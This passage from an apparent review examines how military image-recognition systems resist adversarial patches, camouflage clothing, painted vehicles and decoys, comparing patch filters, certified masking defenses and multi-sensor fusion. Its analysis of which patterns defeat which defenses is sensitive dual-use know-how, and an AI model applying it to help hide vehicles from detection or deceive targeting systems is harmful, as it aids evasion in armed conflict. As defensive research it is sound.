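Most studies find that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but the loss varies widely. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that using a stronger attack during training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy under PGD from 55.8% to 56.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%. For an army that encounters far more ordinary trucks than disguised ones, that gain in robustness does not justify the loss in clean accuracy.

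*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proves that it is in a simple setting. For example, suppose a model has to tell tanks from trucks. The turret is a strong cue that gives the right answer 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint cues, each a number that averages +0.03 for tanks and −0.03 for trucks, with random variation of about 1. A single faint cue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

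Ordinary training will therefore favor the faint cues. An attacker who can shift each of them by 0.06 turns +0.03 into −0.03, and the model is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift has almost no effect on the turret cue. To withstand the attack, a model must rely on the turret, and its clean accuracy drops from 99.9% to 95%. More training data doesn't help in this example, because the faint cues are both useful and easy to manipulate.

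Real images may not be like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections and found it was three to seven times the change that researchers usually allow an attacker. If two classes are more than twice the allowed change apart, an attacked image is still closer to its own class than to the other one. A classifier that is both accurate and robust must then exist, at least for those images. But the measurements cover digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and radar images of a T-62 and a T-72 tank may be much closer together. The result also doesn't show how to find such a classifier with the data and computers available.

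One suggestion is to use a larger model. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both robust and accurate. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues, who found that networks need much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images.

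Larger models are a problem on drones and satellites, where computation, memory and power are limited (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2025). Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank their trained networks by removing the less useful parts and storing the rest at lower precision. AlexNet went from 228 to 12.5 megabytes, while its robust accuracy on vehicles fell only from 75.4% to 73.1%. On a small chip comparable to those built for spacecraft, they cut Attn-CNN's time per image from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds, but its robust accuracy fell by five points. Much of the size that helps during training therefore seems unnecessary afterwards.

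Better training data can also narrow the gap, though more data alone does little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models. On average, attack success was 3.2% lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4% lower with a model ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far larger, less selective collections.

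*FACTUAL* shows how much the choice of training images can matter for radar. Its network trained on three versions of every MSTAR image: the original, one attacked with PGD and one attacked with simulated reflectors. It was also trained to represent all images of the same vehicle type in a similar way, attacked or not. It reached 99.7% clean accuracy and 89.6% under PGD. In the same comparison, plain adversarial training reached only 60.5% on both measures, but with a smaller network. Wickramasinghe and colleagues got clean accuracies of 92% to 98% on MSTAR with plain adversarial training, so the 60.5% clean accuracy probably reflects a weak setup rather than an unavoidable loss.

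The evidence suggests that adversarial training can recover much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Even on CIFAR-10, which has far more data than most military projects, the best of ten models tested in *Auto-ART* (2026) had a robust accuracy of only 70.69%.

Armies have more images than they have labels for. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists methods that add unlabeled images to adversarial training to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In one common version, developers use an existing model to label the new images, then train a second model on those labels. An army that records thousands of drone videos a month has plenty of images for this. However, the second model also trains on the first model's mistakes. If the first model misses a truck, for example, the truck is labeled as background in the new training set.

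## Can a patch be found and removed before it does harm?

Adversarial training requires retraining the detector. An army that already has a detector in service can try to clean the images instead. A filter between the camera and the detector marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch and blanks them out or paints over them. The filter needs a rule for telling a patch from the rest of the scene, and an enemy can get past it with a patch that the rule doesn't catch.

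### Four ways to spot a patch

The most direct method is to train a second neural network on pictures of patches. One such filter, SAC (Segment and Complete), roughly outlines the patch, completes the shape and removes everything inside it. Another, NAPGuard, draws a box around each patch. Both rely on the enemy's patch resembling the ones in the training set.

Other filters measure texture, because computed patches tend to be busier than paint or asphalt. LGS (local gradient smoothing) calculates how sharply the picture changes from one pixel to the next and dampens the areas where it changes most. Jedi calculates entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are, inside a small window that slides across the image:

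$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of pixels in the window that have the value i. A window of uniform gray has an entropy of 0, and one in which 256 shades are equally common has an entropy of 8. Jedi treats windows with unusually high entropy as suspect and fills them in. Gravel and foliage also have varied pixel values, so Jedi's accuracy depends heavily on where the developers set the threshold.

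Jing, Wang and colleagues designed *PAD* to rely less on what a patch looks like. They assume that a patch is unrelated to the objects around it and differs from them in image quality. Their filter therefore measures how much information neighboring areas of the image share and how differently those areas respond to compression.

A third approach uses a model that generates images. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, use a diffusion model, which can fill in missing parts of a picture from what surrounds them:

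1. Divide the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares, hide the black squares and let the model fill them in.
2. Repeat with the white squares hidden, and combine the generated squares into a complete redrawn image.
3. Measure how much each pixel differs between the original and the redrawn image, and smooth the result.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, one with small differences and one with large differences, and replace the second group with the redrawn version.

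The method works if the model redraws a shirt or a road much as it was but can't reproduce a computed pattern. Step 4 always produces two groups, so the filter replaces part of even a clean picture. In the tests, average precision on clean images still rose from 94% to 95%. Ma and colleagues think this happened because the diffusion model and the detectors had learned from the same photographs. Aerial pictures could be harder because each square is 16 pixels wide at the size the model uses. A distant truck could fit inside one square, and the model might fill that square with road.

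The fourth approach works inside the detector. The network computes a list of numbers for each part of the image, and these tend to be larger where there is a patch. Feature norm clipping (FNC) caps the overall magnitude of the numbers in each list. The method is based on the assumption that a patch must produce abnormally large numbers to override the rest of the image.

### Eleven defenses under the same conditions

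Developers usually test a filter on patches they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 defenses the same test. The study used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, then pasted the patches onto people in photographs to make 94,000 images. In the main test, the attacker knew everything about the detector but did not design the patch to get past the filter.

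Without a defense, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.74%. The table gives the results for nine defenses. (The other two are certified defenses, which the team tested separately because their proofs assume limits on the patches.)

| Defense | What it relies on | Average precision, mean | Average precision, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Reconstruction by a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
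| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Network trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | Network trained on patches | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Network trained on patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | Abnormal internal signals | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Reconstruction by a generative model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

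The top three defenses are almost level on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case score by nine points. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced NutNet, a filter that uses a small network to rebuild the image block by block and rejects blocks that don't look like normal data. It didn't help YOLOv7, the most resistant of the eleven detectors, which scored 65% with no defense and 64% with NutNet.

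SAC was the fastest, at 44 milliseconds per image. NutNet took 71 milliseconds and PAD about 30 seconds. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover more than 800 meters in 30 seconds, so PAD is too slow to help steer a weapon. DisPatch took 0.32 seconds on a data-center processor, and Ma and colleagues recommend it mainly for recorded video. Analysts could use it on footage from reconnaissance drones.

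NAPGuard outlined patches far more accurately than any other filter, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. A filter can stop an attack by removing just enough of the patch to break its pattern, while one that finds the whole patch can erase part of the person along with it. The blank area left behind can also cause new errors. In Ma and colleagues' tests of patches that make a detector report nonexistent objects, PAD found the patches and painted them black, but two detectors then reported the black shapes as objects.

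Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 meters, producing 540 frames. Most filters that had done well on edited images did well here too. The exception was PAD, which often mistook people for patches. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on to the patch, which is the view a drone directly overhead would have of a patch on a truck's roof. But the attack was much weaker at 9 meters than close up, so the test provides little evidence of how the filters would perform at 100 meters.

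Rankings also change from test to test. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, PAD scored 87%, NutNet 81% and DisPatch 89%. Their undefended detectors scored 69% under attack, more than twice the figure in the benchmark, so the attacks were much weaker and DisPatch's 89% is not comparable with NutNet's 76.5%. They also attached a printed patch, 12 inches square, to a person. The patch hid the person from an undefended YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the light, and DisPatch cut this to between 17% and 26%. Both ranges are high partly because the team counted the person as hidden whenever the detector's confidence was below 0.9.

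### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Two attacks in the benchmark got past most filters. Both use image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. SAC changed average precision by less than 0.2 points against them. PAD did best, with gains of 10 and 13 points, compared with 34 points against an older, garish patch.

However, natural-looking patches are much less effective. With no defense, the detectors still scored 73% and 71% against them, compared with 34% against the garish patch. NutNet raised the scores against the natural-looking patches to about 81%, a smaller gain than against the garish one, where the score rose to 72%.

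Researchers had thought that filters miss natural-looking patches because these contain less fine detail than garish ones. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) similarly describes LGS as treating patches like noise, which natural-looking patches are not. But when Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail in both kinds, they found little difference. They found that garish patches were statistically similar to one another, while natural-looking ones were less similar to them. A filter that has learned from garish patches therefore has little basis for recognizing a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog, as an attack.

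If this is right, training on more varied patches should help, and it did. Three filters gained 15 points on average after the team retrained them on part of the benchmark. Against one kind of patch missing from the new training set, SAC rose from 4% to 71%. But Adyolo, another filter trained on patches, rose only from 18% to 22% against the same kind, so varied training doesn't guarantee that a filter will cope with new kinds of patch.

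Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much worse a detector does on patches it has never seen. Their software reports whether an image contains a patch but doesn't remove it. When tested on the same patch it was trained on, the best version was right about 99% of the time. When trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best version was right 79.9% of the time on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another. Guessing would give 50%. Adding image noise lowered accuracy by a further five or six points. All the patches were digital. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the 99% figure "can provide a false sense of security", since nobody can predict what patches an enemy will use.

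In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose models that handle both images and text to compare each picture with a library of known patches. The best model was right 98% of the time and the best open model 95%. Such a library would be quick to update because adding a new patch takes no retraining, but someone has to capture the patch first.

### One set of clothes against nine defenses

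Most defenses are designed for patches, which Li and colleagues call the simplest form of physical attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, asked what happens when the pattern gets bigger. (This is a different Zhang from the one in the radar studies.)

They first tested FNC, the method that caps internal signals, against a square patch on a person's body. At the usual patch size, the defended detector scored at least 53%, even when the attacker designed the patch against FNC. The undefended detector scored 37%. They then made the patch 1.5 times as wide, which more than doubled its area, and designed it against FNC. The defense no longer helped. The attacker had the same 300 by 300 pixels to adjust at every size, so the larger patch succeeded because it covered more of the person.

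A person can't easily walk behind a huge board, so the team printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers. They designed it on a computer model of a dressed person against three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one without a defense, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. Two actors then wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew no correct box with a score above 0.5 around the person.

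The clothes succeeded in 96% of images against the undefended detector and in at least 64.84% against each of the nine defended ones, with the lowest rate against adversarial training rather than a filter. IDBD, which combines entropy with sharp changes between pixels, was the best of the methods that clean the image, but the clothes still beat it 70% of the time. They beat LGS 83% of the time and Jedi 88%. Against SAC and NAPGuard, the success rate was exactly the same as with no defense, both for these clothes and for three other sets, which suggests that the two filters removed nothing that mattered.

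In simulation, a random pattern left average precision at 89%, while the computed pattern cut it to 0.03%. This is stronger evidence for the value of the computed design than any of the vehicle tests provides, but the team did not print clothes with a random pattern to repeat the comparison outside simulation.

Greater coverage helps the attacker in several ways. A filter that blanks out a small patch on someone's chest leaves the head, arms and legs for the detector to recognize. If the pattern covers everything from neck to ankle, a filter that finds all of it blanks out most of the person. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their benchmark, where filters found larger patches more easily but the detectors did worse. Full coverage also removes the contrast that some filters depend on, because the edge of the pattern is the edge of the person. A generative model that fills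 in a hidden square in the middle of a large pattern may draw more of the pattern, because all the nearby squares contain it.

### Why the studies disagree about adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues also tested the filters against adaptive attacks. SAC and LGS failed easily, but PAD held up well, and Jedi and Zmask were fairly robust. Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch lost no performance. Zhang and colleagues found that every defense they tried failed against adversarial clothes, including Jedi, one of the sturdier methods in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

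Ma and colleagues' test shows why a small patch has trouble with a filter. Their attacker minimized

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{DisPatch}}$$

where the first term is low when the detector misses the person, the second is low when the diffusion model redraws the patch accurately, and α sets the balance between them. The two aims pulled against each other almost throughout. With α at 0, the patch cut the undefended detector's average precision to 50%. With α at 5, it cut it only to 86%. The patch had become easier to redraw and had lost most of its effect. Zheng and colleagues give the same explanation for Jedi: an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy also weakens it.

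Because the clothes cover the whole body, each part of their pattern can probably be milder while the total effect is still large enough. The attackers in the clothes study didn't need to know about most of the nine defenses, since they designed the pattern against only two, adversarial training and FNC. Clothes designed against the undefended detector alone succeeded 28% of the time against LGS and 25% against IDBD, two of the other defenses. Adding adversarial training and FNC to the design raised those figures to 83% and 70%.

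The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because both studies found SAC and LGS easy to beat, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the strongest filters, PAD, NutNet and DIFFender, which might do better against the clothes. But PAD did well partly because it contains a large, complicated model, which makes it hard to calculate how to change a patch to get past it. The randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model has a similar effect. These features make an attack more laborious, but an effective patch may still exist.

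### A truck painted all over

Filters have worked poorly on vehicles even when the pattern covers only the roof. Wang and colleagues tested PAD on the side-street footage against a roof patch designed for the undefended detector. PAD raised the average confidence score from 0.36 to 0.48, still just below the usual threshold. In one picture with two patched cars, a version of PAD masked only one of the patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch was masked. The researchers suspect that the patch was too smooth to stand out and that clutter such as a construction site made it look more normal. Jedi and SAC gave similar results.

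A pattern covering a whole truck should be even harder to defend against than one on clothes. If the filter recognizes the pattern, it erases the truck as well, and if it doesn't, the pattern reaches the detector intact. This extrapolates from clothes because the tests of whole-vehicle patterns are more limited. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, used a driving simulator and 1:24 scale models of an Audi. If the system passed on the filter's mask along with the cleaned image, the truck-shaped hole would at least show an analyst where to look.

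Full coverage also has practical problems. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns that resemble ordinary splinter camouflage and use a fixed set of printable colors. In simulation, covering whole garments with these patterns sharply reduced detection, but changing the colors largely canceled the effect. Dust, fading or the wrong batch of paint might do the same to a pattern on a truck. A net also sags and shifts. Zhang and colleagues had to design their clothes to tolerate small shifts in the pattern's position because fabric sits differently on different bodies, and a loose net over a truck would probably move more than a shirt.

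## What can be proved about a defense?

A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a particular picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch's pattern or position. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense. A test of a patch filter, by contrast, covers only the patches that the testers tried, and an enemy may design a better one.

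Developers run the proof on a set of labeled test pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of these pictures for which the model's answer is correct and provably cannot be changed by any attack within the stated size. The model's accuracy on the test set under any such attack will be at least that high.

### Double masking on a small grid

Most later work builds on the method in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). The method hides parts of a picture behind blank squares called masks, and it works with any image classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture.

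If a picture of a truck is divided into 6 by 6 cells, and the enemy can add one patch of 2 by 2 cells, the defender can prepare nine masks of 3 by 3 cells. Each mask covers cells 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 horizontally, and one of the same three ranges vertically. Any two neighboring cells fit inside at least one of those ranges, so at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

The developers first apply every pair of masks to the clean picture. There are 36 pairs of different masks, plus nine in which both masks are the same, so the model runs 45 times. If it outputs "truck" every time, the picture is certified.

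Now the enemy puts a patch in the bottom right corner, where only one of the nine masks hides it completely. The software doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one. It goes through these steps:

1. Apply each mask on its own. If all nine labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and pick out the masks that gave a different one.
3. Keep one of those dissenting masks in place and add each of the nine masks in turn. If all nine results match the dissenting label, output it. If not, try the next dissenting mask.
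4. If no dissenting mask passes, output the most common label.

Suppose the model answers "shed" whenever any of the patch is visible. "Shed" then wins the first round by eight to one. But the bottom right mask covers the whole patch, so the picture with that mask is identical to one the developers have already checked. Adding a second mask to it gives "truck" all nine times, so the software outputs "truck".

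A cleverer patch can't do better, because "shed" fails at every step that could output it:

- In step 1, the labels can't all be "shed", because the bottom right mask always gives "truck".
- In step 3, a dissenting mask that leaves the patch visible may give "shed". But one of the nine second masks hides the patch and gives "truck", so the results don't all match.
- In step 4, "shed" can win only if every dissenting mask has failed. The bottom right mask would be one of them, and it passes.

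The proof relies only on pictures that don't show the patch, so it holds even if the attacker controls the answer to every picture that does. The developers therefore don't have to try any attacks.

Xiang and colleagues tested their defense mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 36 masks, which makes 666 combinations to check. Certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended model. A clean picture usually needs only the 36 runs of the first round, but a picture whose first-round predictions disagree can need up to 666. The defense took an average of 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics processor.

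### When a mask hides the evidence

The check fails if even one pair of masks makes the model give the wrong answer. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that this happens to nearly every German road sign. A single mask over the center hides the digits of a speed limit, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs passed. In the smaller of two networks, masks at the edge of the picture caused errors about 3% of the time, but the four over the center caused errors 50% to 59% of the time.

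The remedy is to train the classifier on pictures with pairs of these masks already applied, with extra weight on the central ones. The defense stays the same, so the proof still holds. The patch covered 2.4% of the picture, and each picture took 666 model runs.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
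| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defense did slightly worse under attack than no defense (76.1% and 76.6% for the two networks), because the masks caused classification errors. The last column is less reliable than the third because Saxena and colleagues designed its patches against the undefended model. A patch designed against the defense could lower the figures, though not below the certified accuracy. The team used 2,000 test pictures and trained each network once.

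Military vehicles may pose the same difficulty. If two tanks differ mainly in the shape of the turret, a mask over the turret hides that difference, and training can help only if the rest of the tank contains other clues.

### A higher number with a weaker proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, using only one round of masking. Its masks are smaller and overlap so densely that six of them hide any given patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the software outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the most common one. By the paper's formula, this takes 1,176 model runs per picture, more than double masking needs even in the worst case.

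The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed to hide the patch. They don't prove that the vote then gives the right label. Suppose the six pictures that hide the patch give "truck", as does a seventh in which a sliver of the patch still shows, while the other 1,169 give "shed". "Truck" then has seven votes instead of six, so the software outputs "shed".

One round of masking can guarantee a warning that something is wrong, which is the aim of the methods in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A warning-only defense that Xiang and colleagues tested against the same size of patch reached 74.3%. The 75.5% is therefore more comparable to that figure than to the 62.1% for double masking.

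### Pictures nobody has labeled

Developers measure certified accuracy on test pictures whose correct labels they know, but a drone over a road has no such labels for the pictures it takes. If it photographs a patched truck whose clean picture would have passed the check, double masking will still give the right answer, but its software can't determine that the guarantee applies to that picture.

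Running the check on the drone's own picture doesn't solve the problem, because the check fails if a patch has changed the model's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the answers disagree. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this happens to every successfully attacked picture under the existing masking methods.

Their alternative uses up to four masks at once and can certify a picture that already contains a patch. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the picture. Of the attacked pictures that fooled the undefended model, their method correctly labeled and certified 35.1%, while the earlier method did so for none. With a patch twice as wide, the figure was 24.8%. Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of model runs, but certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours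 on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

### From one label to many objects

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends double masking to models that list every kind of object in a picture. It treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies each answer. It also uses the fact that one patch can't be in two places. In a picture of a dog and several people, for example, a patch might hide the dog only when placed in the bottom left corner and the people only when placed at the top. One patch then can't hide both, so at least one of the two answers is safe.

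With a 2% patch and 36 masks, which give 666 combinations, certified average precision was 44.9% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, compared with 85.3% on clean pictures. On VOC, a similar but easier collection, the figures were 56.0% and 92.6%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap partly to small objects, which the masks can hide. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced the combinations to 136 and lowered the scores by at most two points.

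The model in that study lists objects but doesn't locate them. *ObjectSeeker* applies masking to object detectors, which do both. It divides the picture with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and, for each line, blanks out each side in turn. The detector runs on all 120 masked pictures and the original. If a patch lies on a truck's hood, some line behind the hood will separate the patch from the rest of the truck, and the detector can look for the truck on the side without the patch. The lines stay the same for every patch, so the defender doesn't have to guess the patch's size, although each certificate still applies to a stated size.

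The software now has many boxes around the same truck and must remove the duplicates without letting the attacker erase every box on the truck. It deletes a box found in a half-picture only if a box from the full picture has the same label and covers more than 60% of the half-picture box. Suppose the half-picture box has an area of 100, with 90 on the truck and 10 on the road. Any box that replaces it covers more than 60 of those 100. At most 10 of that can be road, so more than 50 must be truck, and the truck still has a box.

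Certified recall is the proportion of real objects for which this reasoning guarantees a box with the right label. In the main tests, the patch covered 1% of the picture, and the detector was set so that, without an attack, it found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO.

| Position of the patch | Certified recall, VOC | Certified recall, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
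| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

A sheet on a truck's roof belongs in the last row. Even the figures in that row come from a lenient test, which counts a box if it touches any part of the object. A box around the whole picture would count too. An analyst could learn from it that there is a truck somewhere in the picture, but a weapon could not use it to aim.

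### Why randomized smoothing doesn't suit patches

Randomized smoothing is a different way to get a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and outputs the label that the model gives most often. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. If a proportion p of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change with a total size below

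$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A color patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the proof allows a typical change of only 1.16/√3072, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A printed patch can easily change each number by 0.5. The guarantee therefore suits faint changes to the whole picture and is of little use against bold changes in one place.

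Some patch defenses take the vote over small pieces of the picture instead of noisy copies, since a patch can touch only a limited number of pieces. But a model given only pieces is less accurate. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet, three smoothing defenses had clean accuracies of 69% to 71%, about ten points below masking, and certified accuracies of 38% to 41% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

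### The proof in military conditions

All these results come from everyday photographs and road signs, and battlefield conditions differ from the proof's assumptions in several ways, starting with the size of the patch. On a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, Woo and Lee's roof sheet would cover 12% of the area seen from above. In a picture cropped closely around the car, that is six times the usual 2%. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% against one covering a quarter.

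A defender who doesn't know the size of the enemy's patch can assume a large one. Certified accuracy falls steadily as the assumed size grows, but clean accuracy hardly changes. Assuming too small a patch is worse, because the proof then doesn't apply to the enemy's patch.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a smaller test on 500 pictures, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one 2% patch and 45.8% against two 1% patches. Defending against two patches requires masking two places at once, so with 36 masks even a clean picture would take 666 runs instead of 36. The method fails entirely against larger pairs of patches. Zhou and colleagues report that two earlier certified defenses could not certify any picture against two patches that each covered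 about 5% of the image.

In an uncropped picture, the patch and the truck both take up a smaller share of the image. The masks must be able to hide a patch anywhere, so at least one of them will also hide any truck no larger than the assumed patch. That leaves the model only road to classify, and the check normally fails. Cropping around the truck would avoid this, but the software must find the truck first, which a hiding patch is meant to prevent.

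Camouflage over a whole vehicle defeats masks for the same reason that it defeats filters: hiding the whole pattern hides the vehicle too.

Slow processing is a practical obstacle, but it doesn't invalidate the proof. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers almost 19 meters in the 0.67 seconds that double masking takes on average. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 0.08 seconds by using fewer masks, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. *ObjectSeeker* can process 25 frames per second with some shortcuts and eight graphics processors, hardware that is realistic for a ground station but not for a cheap drone. Checking only some of the frames would also save time, but the unchecked frames would have no guarantee.

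The proof doesn't cover decoys. The certificate guarantees only that a patch can't change the model's answer, which may still be wrong. If a wooden decoy looks like a Patriot to the model under every combination of masks, the software can certify the wrong label. *ObjectSeeker* offers no guarantee against false objects, including those that a patch creates, because it keeps every box that the detector draws on the full picture.

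### Is a narrow guarantee worth having?

Supporters of this approach accept that the guarantee is narrow but argue that, within its limits, it is the only protection an adaptive attacker can't undo. A valid certificate can't fail as the filters SAC and LGS did, because the proof already covers every pattern the attacker could choose. Xiang and colleagues describe such guarantees as "a pathway toward ending the arms race between attackers and defenders".

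The proof also assumes that the attacker can set every pixel of the patch exactly, whereas ink, haze and camera angle alter how a real patch appears. The detector should therefore still find more objects under a real attack than the certified figures indicate.

The argument is sound, but it is stronger for uses where the defender can control the conditions. A camera at a checkpoint sees vehicles close up, can spend a second on each, and can be backed by a rule against vehicles carrying large panels or unfamiliar paint. A drone searching a road for distant trucks has none of these advantages. There, even *ObjectSeeker*'s best result for a patch on the object leaves about three-quarters of objects without a guarantee, and that result is for one patch covering 1% of the picture.

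## Do more sensors defeat decoys and camouflage?

A second sensor can help expose a wooden decoy of a Patriot launcher or a truck painted all over, which masks and patch filters can't do. Wood doesn't warm up like a diesel engine, and paint doesn't change a truck's shape. But an enemy can build decoys that copy more than one signature, and researchers have fooled two-sensor systems by attacking only one sensor.

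### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it records | What a decoy truck must copy |
|---|---|---|
| Visible camera | Reflected light | Outline, colors and shadow, as sharply as the enemy's camera can see them |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation from surfaces | Warm engine, exhaust and tires, and the way they cool |
| Radar | Strength, delay and frequency of radio echoes | Layout and strength of the echoes, and speed if the truck is moving |
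| Lidar | Time that laser pulses take to return | Shape in three dimensions |

A trick that can fool one sensor may have no effect on another. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that stickers can fool a camera but barely affect lidar, because they change an object's color but not its shape.

Heat is harder to copy than color because it changes through the day. The power that each square meter of a surface radiates is

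$$j = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a property of the material between 0 and 1. Warming a hood from 20 °C to 60 °C raises its radiation by about two-thirds. Changing the material can have a larger effect. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, give an emissivity of about 0.15 for polished aluminum and 0.90 for industrial ceramics, a sixfold difference at the same temperature.

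A deceiver can imitate or disguise a warm engine with heaters or with a mosaic of materials. Huang and colleagues prefer the mosaic because wind and sunlight disrupt a heated pattern, while the contrast between materials persists. They tested the mosaic only in simulation, and their formula omits reflection. A surface with an emissivity of 0.15 reflects about 85% of incoming infrared radiation. If the truck and everything around it are at the same temperature, this reflection exactly offsets the lower emission, and the pattern disappears.

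### How much two sensors add

Suppose a real truck passes a sensor's check 90% of the time and a simple decoy passes 30% of the time. A pass is then three times as likely from a truck as from a decoy. If a second sensor has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first, the likelihood ratio for two passes is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.3} = 9$$

If the enemy has put out four decoys for every truck, an object has a 20% chance of being a truck before either sensor checks it. When trucks are nine times as likely as decoys to pass both checks, an object that passes both has a 69% chance of being a truck. That chance stays at 20% if the decoys pass both checks as often as trucks do.

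Most decoys will be in between. If one decoy in ten is a perfect copy and the rest are simple, the ratio for two passes falls from 9 to 5. It also falls if the same decoys tend to pass both checks. Suppose a simple decoy passes both checks 30% of the time and otherwise fails both, perhaps because fog or distance affects the two sensors alike. The ratio is then 0.81/0.3, or 2.7, slightly worse than for a pass from one sensor.

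The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the sensors:

| Rule | Real trucks accepted | Simple decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 9% |
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 51% |

If a system reports a target only when both sensors detect it, a decoy has to fool both, but a truck can hide by fooling one. If a detection by either sensor is enough, a truck has to hide from both, but a decoy needs to fool only one, so neither rule makes both kinds of deception harder.

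### Where a false signal gets in

Few modern systems use a rule this simple. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of combining a camera with lidar.

In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule or a small model combines the detectors' outputs. A false signal stays within one detector until that last step. Cao and colleagues note that a combining rule is easier to inspect than a neural network, and that engineers can write safety requirements directly into it.

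Data-level fusion combines sensor data before detection. The software matches each lidar point to a camera pixel, adds information from that pixel to the point, and passes the points to the detector. If a false lidar point lands on a false patch of image, the software joins them into one convincing piece of evidence.

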